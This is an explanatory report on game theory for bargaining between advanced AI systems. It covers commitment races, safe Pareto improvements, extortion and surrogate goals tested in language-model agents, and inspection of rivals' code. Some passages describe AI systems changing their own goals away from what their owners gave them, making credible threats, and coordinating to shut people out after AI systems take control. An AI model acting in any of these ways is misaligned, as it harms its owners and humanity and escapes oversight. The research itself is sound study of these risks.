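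Some critics think that only foolish agents would enter commitment races. A sensible agent would not give in to a demand just because it came first, so its rivals would gain nothing by hurrying. Those who worry about these races accept that wise agents might behave this way, but doubt that the first powerful AI systems will be that wise. They have also found it hard to turn this way of responding to demands into a general rule for making decisions.

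*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an artificial superintelligence could escape a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. The author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, and then claimed only that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

### Agents that want to fight

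So far, both sides have cared only about what they get for themselves. An agent might also be spiteful, meaning that it values harm to the other side. Clifton counts spite among "conflict-prone preferences", which make agents more willing to fight by shrinking the range of settlements they prefer to war.

In the earlier example of a war over a prize worth 100, fighting was worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both preferred any split that gave A between 50 and 70. Now suppose that each side counts every unit the other gets as half a unit lost. If A gets *x*, a settlement is worth *x* − ½(100 − *x*) to A, while war is worth 50 − ½ × 30 = 35. So A rejects any share below about 57, and by the same reasoning B rejects any split that gives A more than about 63. The bargaining range shrinks from 20 to less than 7. If each side counted the other's gains as a full loss, only the 60–40 split would remain,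 and even a tiny disagreement about the odds could start a war.

An agent may also be unforgiving and would rather punish its opponent forever than accept anything except its preferred settlement. Two unforgiving agents with different preferred settlements would behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, although neither had chosen to commit. Inspection could warn each about the other, but it would not create a settlement that both preferred to fighting.

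Clifton suggests that training could produce such preferences by accident. If developers select the systems that do best relative to their opponents, a system can gain by accepting a loss when its opponent loses more. A system that learns from human behavior might also copy aggressive habits that people would disown on reflection. The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in language models.

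### Making collisions less costly

Agents that cannot agree on what is fair might still agree to limit the damage when bargaining fails. In an early proposal, from a 2019 research agenda by the Effective Altruism Foundation, each agent commits to carrying out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split. In the 60/40 example, if each side expects to get 40 on average from playing the game as it stands, both should prefer a 50–50 split. But the agenda calls this brittle, because it fails if the agents use different bargaining rules or estimate the payoffs slightly differently. It also fails if both agents are optimistic. An agent that thinks its rival is only 10% likely to demand 60 expects to get 55 from playing the game, so it will turn down 50.

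Safe Pareto improvements are designed for agents that disagree in this way. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds whatever strategies the parties would otherwise have used, so they do not have to agree on what would have happened. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) asked whether people who delegate a game to representatives could jointly change the representatives' instructions so that everyone was guaranteed to do at least as well as before. One such change is to add a surrogate goal, a harmless extra aim that draws threats away from what an agent's owner values. Another is for two sides to bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one if they fail to agree.

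DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements from renegotiation programs. Each contains a default program, which is whatever its owner would otherwise have submitted, and a rule that proposes replacements for bad outcomes. A replacement may not leave either side worse off than the outcome it replaces. The program works as follows:

1. It reads the other side's program and checks whether that is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its own default.
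2. If so, it works out what would happen if the two default programs played each other.
3. It compares the replacements that the two sides' rules propose for that outcome.
4. If the replacements match, it carries out its part of the new outcome. If not, it does what its default would have done.

Suppose both defaults always demand 60, and both rules replace a fight with an outcome that gives each side 40 instead of 10. If B's default demands 40, A still gets 60. A's renegotiation program backs down only if the other side does too, so unlike the withdrawable demand, it does not give way to an opponent that locks in 60.

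Renegotiation can replace one conflict with a less destructive one. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. Their renegotiation programs keep both demands but replace the doomsday device with an ordinary struggle for control.

### What the proofs guarantee

If both sides switch to renegotiation programs with the same rule for replacing outcomes, the design of the programs ensures that neither side ends up worse off than if their defaults had played each other. Showing that each side would choose to switch is harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that neither side expects to lose by switching if it is certain that the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Here, not punishing means that whenever the two programs fail to renegotiate,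 the other side's program responds to the new program just as it would have responded to the default. The proof allows the sides to be wrong about which programs they will face.

The two sides might still propose different replacements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable replacements, which can depend on the other side's program. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other. They prove that, under further assumptions about punishment, each side is willing to accept replacements that guarantee each side at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. In the 60/40 example, the efficient outcomes are 60–40, 40–60 and lotteries between them, so each side is guaranteed at least 40.

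The guarantee stops at 40 because a more generous fallback would reward aggression. Suppose A demands 60 by default, and the two sides would split 50–50 instead of fighting. B would get 40 by giving way but 50 by demanding 60 and renegotiating. If the fallback gives each side 40, B gets 40 either way and gains nothing by escalating.

More extreme demands weaken the guarantee. If A could demand all 100, the worst efficient outcome for B would be 0, less than the 10 it gets by fighting. The theorem helps most when fighting is much worse than giving in completely. It assumes that both sides submit their programs independently, know each other's payoffs, and can read each other's code precisely enough to recognize a renegotiation program.

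### Improvements without reading minds

Some safe Pareto improvements require much less inspection. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching what happens, without seeing how anyone made a decision. In its main example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and each can send its navy or make a diplomatic announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If both send their navies, they go to war and each gets −10.

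The countries agree to play a "token game" first. Each writes down a move in secret, they reveal the moves together, and they then take the actions they agreed on for that combination. They choose these actions so that every payoff *v* in the original dispute becomes 0.6*v* + 2. A country that sends its navy alone still gets 5, but the other now gets 2, joint announcements give each side 3.2, and a clash does less damage. Since the rescaling leaves each country's incentives unchanged, Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that both will make the same choices as before. Under that assumption, both countries do at least as well as they would have in the original dispute.

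Token games cannot help in the 60/40 example. The 60–40 and 40–60 outcomes already use the whole resource, so a safe improvement cannot change them. Each side's payoffs of 60 and 40 therefore stay fixed, and a linear rescaling that preserves two different payoffs preserves all of them, including the 10 from fighting. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that agents can do more if they can credibly reveal what they would have done by default and jointly commit to act on it. A safe improvement then exists whenever the game has a wasteful outcome that rational play does not rule out. Mutual inspection could reveal what each agent would have done by default.

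Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, offer another way out that uses an outside bettor. In the 60/40 example, A and B would agree never to fight and would sell the bettor a security. They would then announce their demands, divide the resource peacefully, keep only their payoffs from the table, and pay the rest to the security's holder. The holder would get 80 if both demanded 60, 20 if both demanded 40, and nothing otherwise. A buyer who thought each side would demand 60 with probability 0.4 would value the security at 0.16 × 80 + 0.36 × 20 = 20. A and B would each receive 10 from the sale, and their incentives to demand 60 or 40 would stay the same. This works only if A and B make no other commitments before the sale, because otherwise they could raise the price by making a clash more likely.

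Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Token games in which the players could pay each other produced safe improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the gains were larger. But payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to adopt.

### What remains unsettled

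The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely. Its agenda gives reasons to doubt several of the assumptions behind the 2024 proofs. Real agents may commit at different times and try to influence one another by going first. The center says its unpublished work suggests the main argument still holds in this case, but it has not checked the details. Agents might also bargain harder against everyone who uses renegotiation, without looking at the details of their programs, which would undermine the assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation.

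The agenda also identifies a flaw in the 2024 algorithm, which offers its fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of renegotiation. An opponent therefore has little to lose by bargaining more aggressively. In the 60/40 example, B gets 40 whether it gives way or demands 60 and renegotiates, but A's share drops from 60 to 40 if B renegotiates. Offering the fallback only to opponents that have not raised their demands would probably fix this, but the charity has not yet formally confirmed that it would.

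A related problem is that an agent that expects renegotiation to soften any conflict may choose a more aggressive default from the start, just as people take more risks when they are insured. The agenda considers two conditions to rule this out. The first requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not its opponent takes part in the improvement. The second requires it to make the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that its opponent would not take part. An agent that always demands 60, but would have demanded only 50 with that knowledge, meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers disagree about whether the second is necessary.

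Timing may matter as much as theory, because an AI system that has irrevocably committed to an unconditional demand cannot add a renegotiation clause when it later meets a rival that has one. The charity plans to test whether current models recommend such commitments, and to persuade AI companies to keep renegotiation possible.

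## The view that a readable agent invites exploitation and extortion

A house buyer who would pay up to $500,000 doesn't tell the seller, because the seller would then ask for $500,000. An AI system that lets others read its code or weights may reveal this kind of information before bargaining starts. Critics of the hopeful view therefore expect inspection to help whoever reads an agent and harm the agent, whether or not it also prevents wars.

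People who hold this view have several dangers in mind. An opponent that can predict an agent's moves can beat it in a contest. A counterpart that knows the worst terms the agent would accept can offer exactly those terms. Anyone prepared to do harm can work out which threats the agent would give in to. These dangers call for different defenses, some of which work only if others can read the agent.

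### Being predicted in a contest

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game in which two players each pick a whole number, say from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, the second player pays the first 1. Otherwise, the first pays the second 1. When both pick at random, the numbers match one time in ten, so the second player gains 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per round on average. But if the first player can run the second player's program beforehand and see the number, the second player loses 1 every round. The paper proves that in any game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player never benefits from the opponent having the ability to simulate them.

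The proof assumes that simulating a program reproduces even its random choices. A program could prevent this by drawing its number at the moment of play from a source its opponent cannot see. An opponent that reads the instruction "pick any number from 1 to 10 with equal probability" still guesses right only one time in ten. In principle, a good random strategy gives this protection in every two-player contest of this kind, so prediction is the easiest of the dangers to guard against. Randomizing does not protect an agent whose code contains exploitable flaws.

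Language models make it easier to respond to a strategy that others can read. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had a language model read the code of another player's strategy, write the best response it could, and improve that response using feedback from trial games. They tested this on coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where a good response helps both players. The method doesn't depend on the players sharing aims, so it could presumably produce code for beating an opponent too.

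### Being offered the least one would take

The standard model of the second danger is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share of 100. The responder either accepts, or refuses and leaves both with nothing. If the responder is a program and the proposer can see from its code that it accepts 1, the proposer offers 1 and keeps 99.

Now suppose the proposer cannot read the code and thinks the responder's threshold, the lowest offer it accepts, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50. The responder then accepts an offer of *x*, up to 50, with probability *x*/50, so the proposer expects to keep (100 − *x*) × *x*/50. An offer of 25 leaves the proposer with 37.5 on average, 40 leaves it with 48, and 50 leaves it with 50. Offering more than 50 only gives money away, so the best offer is 50. A responder that would have accepted 1 gets 50 because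 the proposer doesn't know its threshold.

Secrecy can hurt the responder too. If the proposer thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, its best offer is still 50, which half of possible responders refuse. A responder with a threshold of 60 gets nothing, although a proposer that could read its code would have offered it 60 and kept 40.

Readability greatly disadvantages the responder that accepts 1, but it helps the one that has visibly bound itself to refuse less than 60. A proposer can benefit in the same way by binding itself to offering 1 and showing this to a responder that is still free to choose, which must then take 1 or get nothing. Visibility gives the advantage to whoever is bound first, so it can set off commitment races. An agent loses if others can read it and it still adapts to what they do.

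*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten language models use information about each other's limits. In one experiment, a buyer and a seller run by the same model negotiated a price. The shortest version was an ultimatum game, in which one agent named a price and the other accepted or refused. When the agents knew only that some price would suit both, GPT-5.1 sellers who went first captured 68.8% of the gains in the deals they made. When both agents could see each other's exact limits, the sellers' share rose to 97.3%. When the buyer went first, the same change in information reduced the sellers' share from 27.4% to 0.4%.

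The responders could also see the proposers' limits, but could do little with the information. In a further comparison, only the seller could see the other side's limit. This raised sellers' average gains for all ten models when the seller made the offer. When the buyer made it, sellers' gains stayed the same or fell for nine of the ten. Longer negotiations helped some responders. With six messages, GPT-5.1 sellers got 74.5% when they started and 32.6% when they didn't, but Grok 4.7 sellers still got 98.7% and 17.4%.

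Visible limits can also hurt both sides. In Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without seeing the others'. When they could see everyone's exact values and costs, instead of only how these ranked, sellers asked for more above their costs with every model, and buyers offered further below what the item was worth to them with nine models. Many offers were then too low to meet the asking prices. The total gains of Claude Opus 5.5 agents fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%, and those of Grok 4.7 agents from 97.4% to 62.1%.

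*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found that knowing the other side's limit could be a disadvantage. Five language models haggled over groceries and other cheap goods for up to six rounds, with both sides naming prices simultaneously. When only one side knew the other's limit, the side with the exposed limit captured about 58–70% of the gains. The informed agents tended to move toward the uninformed agents' ambitious prices.

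This changed when the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit. In one version, a trained seller that knew the buyer's limit pushed the average price above it, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. Companies have an obvious reason to train their negotiating agents this way, so the generosity of untrained models offers little lasting protection.

The rules of the two experiments probably explain part of the difference in their results. An agent that makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer can exploit a known limit by naming a price just inside it, but over several rounds of simultaneous offers, it also has to hold out for that price. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that bargain on a user's behalf, uses a scripted opponent that offers exactly the agent's limit once the agent reveals it, and never moves from that offer. This opponent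 is deliberately harsher than language models usually are.

### Being threatened

Suppose B demands 30 from A and threatens to inflict a loss of 100 if A refuses. B would lose 10 and gain nothing by carrying out the threat. This is extortion, because B would have no reason to harm A except to make it comply. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, the players can only threaten to walk away.

| | B makes no threat | B binds itself to the threat |
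|---|---|---|
| **A pays if threatened** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −30, B gets 30 |
| **A never pays** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −100, B gets −10 |

If A's code shows that it pays when threatened, B gains 30 by threatening it. If the code shows that A never pays, B would lose 10 by binding itself to a threat, so it leaves A alone. Being readable protects A completely in this case, provided B reads the code before binding itself.

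If B commits first and A is still free to choose, A can see in B's code that it will lose 100 if it refuses, so it pays 30. If each side commits before reading the other's code, A refuses, B carries out the threat, and both are worse off than if they had never met. A policy of never paying can therefore deter the threat or bring about the harm, depending on who committed first and what the other side knew at the time.

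A may have to choose its policy without knowing whether B is already bound. Suppose A thinks B is bound with probability *r*, and expects a B that is still free to threaten only agents that pay. A then always loses 30 if its policy is to pay, and loses 100*r* on average if its policy is to refuse, so refusing is better as long as *r* is below 0.3. If B cannot read A, it has to guess too. If B thinks A will pay with probability *q*, it expects to gain 30*q* − 10(1 − *q*) by binding itself. This is positive whenever *q* is above one quarter, so B can profit even if most of its threats fail.

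Without inspection, A could doubt that B would spend 10 to gain nothing. Readable code could remove this doubt. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) defines commitment problems as the inability to make credible threats or promises. A tool that made promises credible could also make threats credible. Leskelä draws this conclusion in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*. Credible commitments could make threats more practical and so destroy much of what almost any agent values.

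### When only one side can read the other

One-way inspection can help both sides when the only problem is trust. In an example from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI from the company Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it will earn $50,000, which Alice and Bobble will split. But Bobble may have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Alice expects this and declines, so neither gains anything.

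Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate what the AI will do. If Alice always paid, Bobble would never cheat and the fee would be wasted, but if Alice never paid, Bobble would always cheat. In the cooperative equilibrium, Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice runs the simulation five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. Lowering the fee would not change how often Alice checks, but at $1,000 Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time.

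Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove a general version of this result. If lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, and simulation takes few enough resources, there is a new equilibrium that both players prefer to any in the original game. The old equilibria may survive too, so Alice and Bobble could still be stuck in the one where Alice expects Bobble to cheat and doesn't check.

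Simulation makes both sides worse off when cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose two partners can start a business that would earn each of them 100. One partner will keep its profits in an account with a four-letter password. The other could try to guess it and steal the money, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means prison. Without simulation, nobody guesses and the business goes ahead. If the second partner could easily simulate how the first chooses passwords, it would steal the money. The first partner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

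The ability to read an opponent can hurt the reader. In another of the paper's games, the reader gets 2 and the other player gets 1 if simulation is impossible. With simulation, the other player can choose a move that would otherwise always be a mistake, because it knows the reader will see the move and respond. The reader's best response then gives the reader 1 and the other player 2. This can happen even if simulation is free and optional.

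Like a proposer facing a program that rejects any offer below 60, the reader sees a fixed policy and chooses the best response to it. In Chicken, where each side wants the other to give way, a reader that always simulates its opponent has to give way if the opponent has committed to standing firm. This prevents a collision but leaves the reader worse off than the opponent.

These results provide little evidence about extortion because the paper assumes that the simulator always chooses the best response to what it sees. The model therefore excludes a simulator that reads its victim's code and then commits to a threat that it would be worse off carrying out. The paper also assumes that simulation is perfectly accurate and that the simulated agent cannot tell it apart from reality.

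### Refusing by policy

The simplest defense against extortion is a visible policy of never giving in. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an AI could adopt such a policy by changing its goals so that giving in to blackmail would itself count as a serious loss. (The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.) If potential blackmailers could see the change, they would probably leave the AI alone.

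Blackmail is hard to define. An agent that won't accept less than $80 when dividing $100 seems close to a blackmailer, but an agent that insists on $50 seems reasonable, and so does a barista who won't hand over a coffee without being paid $3.95. A policy of refusing every demand backed by a possible loss would rule out much ordinary trade. Miller and colleagues add that the AI might still want to be able to bribe some of its enemies into becoming allies.

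In easy cases, A can recognize extortion by asking whether the other side would have a reason to do the harm anyway. The barista has a reason to withhold coffee from people who don't pay, but B has no reason to spend 10 on hurting A. Inspection could help A apply this test by showing what B wants. But B could prepare for the test by giving itself a desire for revenge, which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro suggested in 2008 as a way to deter attackers. B would then have its own reason to punish A for refusing. To recognize this as extortion, A would need to know both what B's goal was and why B had acquired it.

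An agent that openly weighs every threat by its probability and size is also vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which someone claims the power to inflict an astronomical loss and demands a small payment to refrain. Even if the agent gives this claim a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, a large enough threatened loss makes paying look worthwhile. Someone who can read the agent's code could calculate how large a loss to threaten. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might change its goals to make itself immune to such threats.

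### Surrogate goals

A visible refusal still leads to the full harm if B has already committed to carrying out its threat or doesn't understand A's policy. Surrogate goals are meant to make a threat harmless to the agent's owner even if it is carried out. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a business rival, Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as her spending it on the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and if the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob's business is unharmed.

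In the extortion example, A's owner could make A treat B burning 10 of its own money as if it were a loss of 100. B could then demand 30 and threaten to burn the 10. A would pay or refuse just as it would have before. If it refuses, B still loses 10, but A's owner loses nothing instead of 100. B does as well as before, so it has no reason to resist the change. A policy of never paying, by contrast, takes away B's chance of getting 30. A's owner also doesn't have to judge the strength of B's bargaining position, which it would need to do if it tried to buy B off.

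A surrogate goal works only under several conditions. B must believe that A has the goal, which inspection could help show. A must care about the substitute harm exactly as much as the real one. If A cared less, B would go back to threatening the real harm, and if A cared more, B could extract more than before. The substitute must be harmless to A's owner and require the same resources from B as the original. Even then, B has no reason to prefer the new threat. A's owner could give B a reason by making A slightly less willing to give in to real threats, but this would be risky if B ignored the surrogate goal and threatened real harm anyway.

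Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving language models a surrogate goal, using 101 written scenarios. Each scenario had a real threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and the aim was for the model to give in to both equally often. Simply telling the model to adopt the goal worked badly. Two approaches worked much better. One was to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples. The other divided the task into three steps:

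1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a threat against the surrogate goal.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the scenario with the corresponding real threat.
3. In a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals, the model responds to the rewritten scenario.

The fresh conversation matters because a model informed that the threat is harmless might be less likely to give in, and it would then no longer weigh the two harms equally.

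A surrogate goal should also have no effect when there is no threat. An agent that cared about burning money in general might waste resources campaigning against an art installation that burned banknotes. The researchers tested this in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1–5%, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%.

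The experiments used models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and newer models would probably follow the three steps more reliably. The models could only give in or refuse, which is a harder problem because real targets have other options, such as running positive advertisements to counter negative ones. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The tests also used fixed scenarios instead of live opponents, so they do not show whether a real threatener would switch to the harmless threat.

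### Why observable goals may change

Miller and colleagues describe another version of the same idea. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible expects to meet hostile agents, so it visibly changes itself to strongly dislike green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal.

They argue more generally that an AI has reason to change its goals if it expects the change to serve its old goals better, it cares about how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. The change might make its promises believable, its threats more frightening, or its demands firmer. An AI that nobody could read would gain nothing by changing its goals for these purposes, because nobody would respond to the change. Inspection therefore gives an AI a reason to abandon the goals its owner gave it. Similarly, a company whose agents are open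 to rivals' inspection has reason to train them to have goals that help them bargain, even if those goals are not quite the company's own.

A series of such changes can leave an AI with goals it would originally have hated. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips allies itself with one that wants thumbtacks, and both change their goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their shared goal, giving in is worthwhile because the three can make so many thumbtacks together. The first AI therefore ends up wanting to rid the universe of paperclips, even though it agreed to every change.

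The AI could protect itself by refusing any later change that would be bad by its original standards. But its allies have reason to distrust this safeguard if it makes their shared goal easier to abandon. They will also worry that the AI has hidden a way to switch back to its old goals.

Miller and colleagues expect the pressure to change goals to be greatest where many AI systems compete for the resources they need to survive. If the systems whose goals are most devoted to being attractive allies and difficult victims get the most resources, the survivors may keep almost nothing of what they originally wanted. This prediction depends on three strong assumptions: falling slightly behind is fatal, all the systems have the same technology, and they fail to agree on a limit. An AI far more powerful than everyone else has no such reason to change its goals.

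### Declining to verify a threat

B's threat works only if A believes it. Leskelä points out that verifying another AI system's commitments may take substantial resources and require both sides' cooperation. Trading partners would share this work because both want the deal, but the target of a threat has no reason to help prove that the threat is serious. Leskelä compares this to human law, where a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract committing him to kill the hostages if no ransom is paid. Inspection that requires cooperation would therefore favor promises over threats.

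In the extortion example, if B expects A not to look, it has little reason to bind itself, since it would probably have to spend 10 and gain nothing. B could still bind itself and hope that A changes its mind, but Leskelä considers this unwise. A's refusal to look is similar to a defense in DiGiovanni's model of bargaining, where an agent can block itself from learning about the other side's commitments. It also has the same weakness, which is that it doesn't prevent the loss of 100 if B has already bound itself.

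The defense also depends on verification being difficult. If B could publish a proof that anyone could check at a glance, A might find it hard to remain ignorant. A may also need to look at B's commitments for other reasons, such as trade, and could come across the threat while doing so.

Leskelä identifies an important exception in simple automatic devices, whose workings are obvious from the outside. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union is thought to have built a system that could launch a nuclear counterattack based on sensor readings, with little human involvement. Such devices are well suited to destructive threats, because "destroy this if that happens" is a simple rule, but poorly suited to complicated trade agreements. If AI systems could build such devices before they could read one another's reasoning, they would be able to make credible threats before they could make most credible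 promises.

Leskelä also suggests that AI systems could work together to build a more capable arbitrator, which would check commitments they could not verify themselves. They could give it a rule against certifying threats. Most of them would have reason to support this rule, because extortion destroys value on average and any of them could become a target.

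## What inspection would do to a world of several rival AI systems

AI systems would build an arbitrator together only in a multipolar world, because a single dominant system would have nobody to bargain with. Even in a multipolar world, the arbitrator might not last. Leskelä expects that it would have to remain much more capable than the systems it checked and keep growing as they grew. They would stop maintaining it once it used more resources than the deals it made possible were worth.

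People have a stake in how many powerful AI systems survive. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about a tenth will be on people's side, and people may also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several systems are safer than one, unless the systems fight so persistently that people become casualties.

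Inspection could help a world of several rival AI systems last by letting the rivals check that treaties are working. It could also end that world if systems that can verify one another merge or form a bloc that nobody else can resist. A gloomier forecast is that inspection would set off races and wars by showing each system who is ahead, who is vulnerable and when to strike.

### Treaties that rivals can check

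Arms races are puzzling for the same reason as wars. Both sides could agree on the balance of power they expect arming to produce, and save the money. They rarely do, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete, because a state could prove its compliance by allowing inspections. But an inspector who can see whether a military base holds banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

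The earlier dispute illustrates both requirements. The prize is worth 100, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war costs each side 10. Suppose they settle on 60 for A and 40 for B. B could raise its share to 60 by secretly building weapons, but if A catches it, A cuts B's share to 30. If A catches cheating with probability *d*, B expects 60 − 30*d* from cheating, so it complies only if *d* is at least two thirds. A also has to keep the deal, but if inspections teach it enough to raise its chance of winning above 0.7, war becomes worth more than 60 to A, and it will attack or demand better terms. The treaty works only if some form of inspection meets both conditions.

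Coe and Vaynman find this problem in arms races that account for almost 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections, although it had little to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without the other country's permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

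Readable software could make the problem easier. Clifton suggests that a copy of A's inspector could examine a copy of B and report only whether B was complying. That would work well for a promise about B's behavior, but less well for a limit on weapons or data centers, which lie outside B's code.

An AI system's internals may also be among its owner's most sensitive secrets. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate frontier AI systems with carefully chosen inputs. A rival that could study a system's weights could more easily find such inputs. Even joint safety research can expose sensitive information. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of estimating how much damage AI-enabled hacking could do to a country's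 digital infrastructure, which may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.

The case for inspection is strongest if ignorance of rivals' capabilities is the main danger. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could easily both expect to win a war. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from this ambiguity before AGI arrives or from the race to build it. Inspection would reduce the ambiguity, but it could make the race worse.

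### A peace that leaves people out

The economist Robin Hanson hopes that laws will protect people once machines are far more capable than they are. His essay *Prefer Law To Values* compares people in that world to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly care whether the locals respect property rights. If AI systems keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect people's savings, people could live comfortably on those savings in a very rich world. It would then make sense to help today's legal institutions survive into the age of AI.

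This hope depends on AI systems needing the law for themselves. An AI that robbed people would undermine rules that protect its own property and alarm other systems, which could be robbed next. Dai replies in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that systems able to merge into a single successor would have no reason to use law to keep the peace, let alone laws that also cover people. Efforts to preserve legal institutions for people's sake would then probably fail.

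Inspection could weaken Hanson's protection even if no systems merged. When AI systems can't read one another, a system that robs people gives the rest a reason to fear it. When they can read its code, they may find a rule to respect the property of every readable party and nobody else's. They would then have no reason to fear it, and each could adopt the same rule.

Some people who expect AI systems to coordinate well see a precedent in colonial history. European states fought one another constantly, but they also had treaties, alliances and a balance of power. A Native American leader would have made a disastrous mistake by relying on these arrangements to protect any tribe that registered as a nation and signed its own treaties. The colonial powers could be bitter rivals and still act together against outsiders, as eight foreign powers did when they sent troops to China in 1900 to put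 down the Boxer Rebellion. Local allies who had helped one European power against another often got little from the eventual settlement.

This cooperation also did not stop the colonial powers from fighting one another in 1914. AI systems might likewise shut people out of their agreements without merging or reaching a lasting peace among themselves.

Others think law will survive because the ability to coordinate will grow gradually. Today's AI systems cannot merge. When AI systems take control of the world from people, they may coordinate only somewhat better than people do. They would still need laws, because even the powerful usually lose less by working within a legal system than by fighting. If power concentrated in fewer and fewer systems, people could notice and pull back before the harm became extreme.

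Gradual change would give people time, but it would not determine where the process ends. Laws written while AI systems still needed them would have to stay in force after the systems had found something better. People could react only to changes they could see, and the important agreements might be in code that only AI systems could understand.

### Trust between similar systems

AI systems probably won't all be able to inspect one another equally well. Leskelä expects them to find it easier to verify systems with a similar design or a shared history. Copies of one model, or systems built from the same components, might understand each other well but not other systems. AI systems could therefore divide into groups whose members trust one another, and these groups might not match the alliances of the companies and countries that own them.

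A system that can verify members of two groups could act as an intermediary between them. In Leskelä's example, A and B can trust each other because they share many components, and B and C can because they share a history. A and C cannot trust each other directly, but they can still make agreements through B.

Suppose that A and C could earn 60 from a joint project, and B would contribute only by vouching for each to the other. Leskelä mentions the Myerson value, a rule for dividing gains that rewards whoever makes cooperation possible. To apply it, imagine the systems joining the project one at a time in random order, with whoever makes the project possible getting credit for the whole 60. A and C cannot trust each other without B, so the project becomes possible only when the last of the three joins. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 20 on average. The table compares this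 with two other cases, one where A and C can verify each other directly and one where a fourth system, D, can vouch for them as well as B can.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A and C verify each other directly** | 30 | 0 | 30 | – |
| **Only B can vouch for them** | 20 | 20 | 20 | – |
| **Either B or D can vouch for them** | 25 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

As the only trusted link, B earns a third of the gains, so it has a reason to keep A and C unreadable to each other and to keep D out. Becoming readable to each other would be worth up to 20 to A and C together. The Myerson value is one reasonable way to divide the gains, but a sole link that could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer might get nearly all of them.

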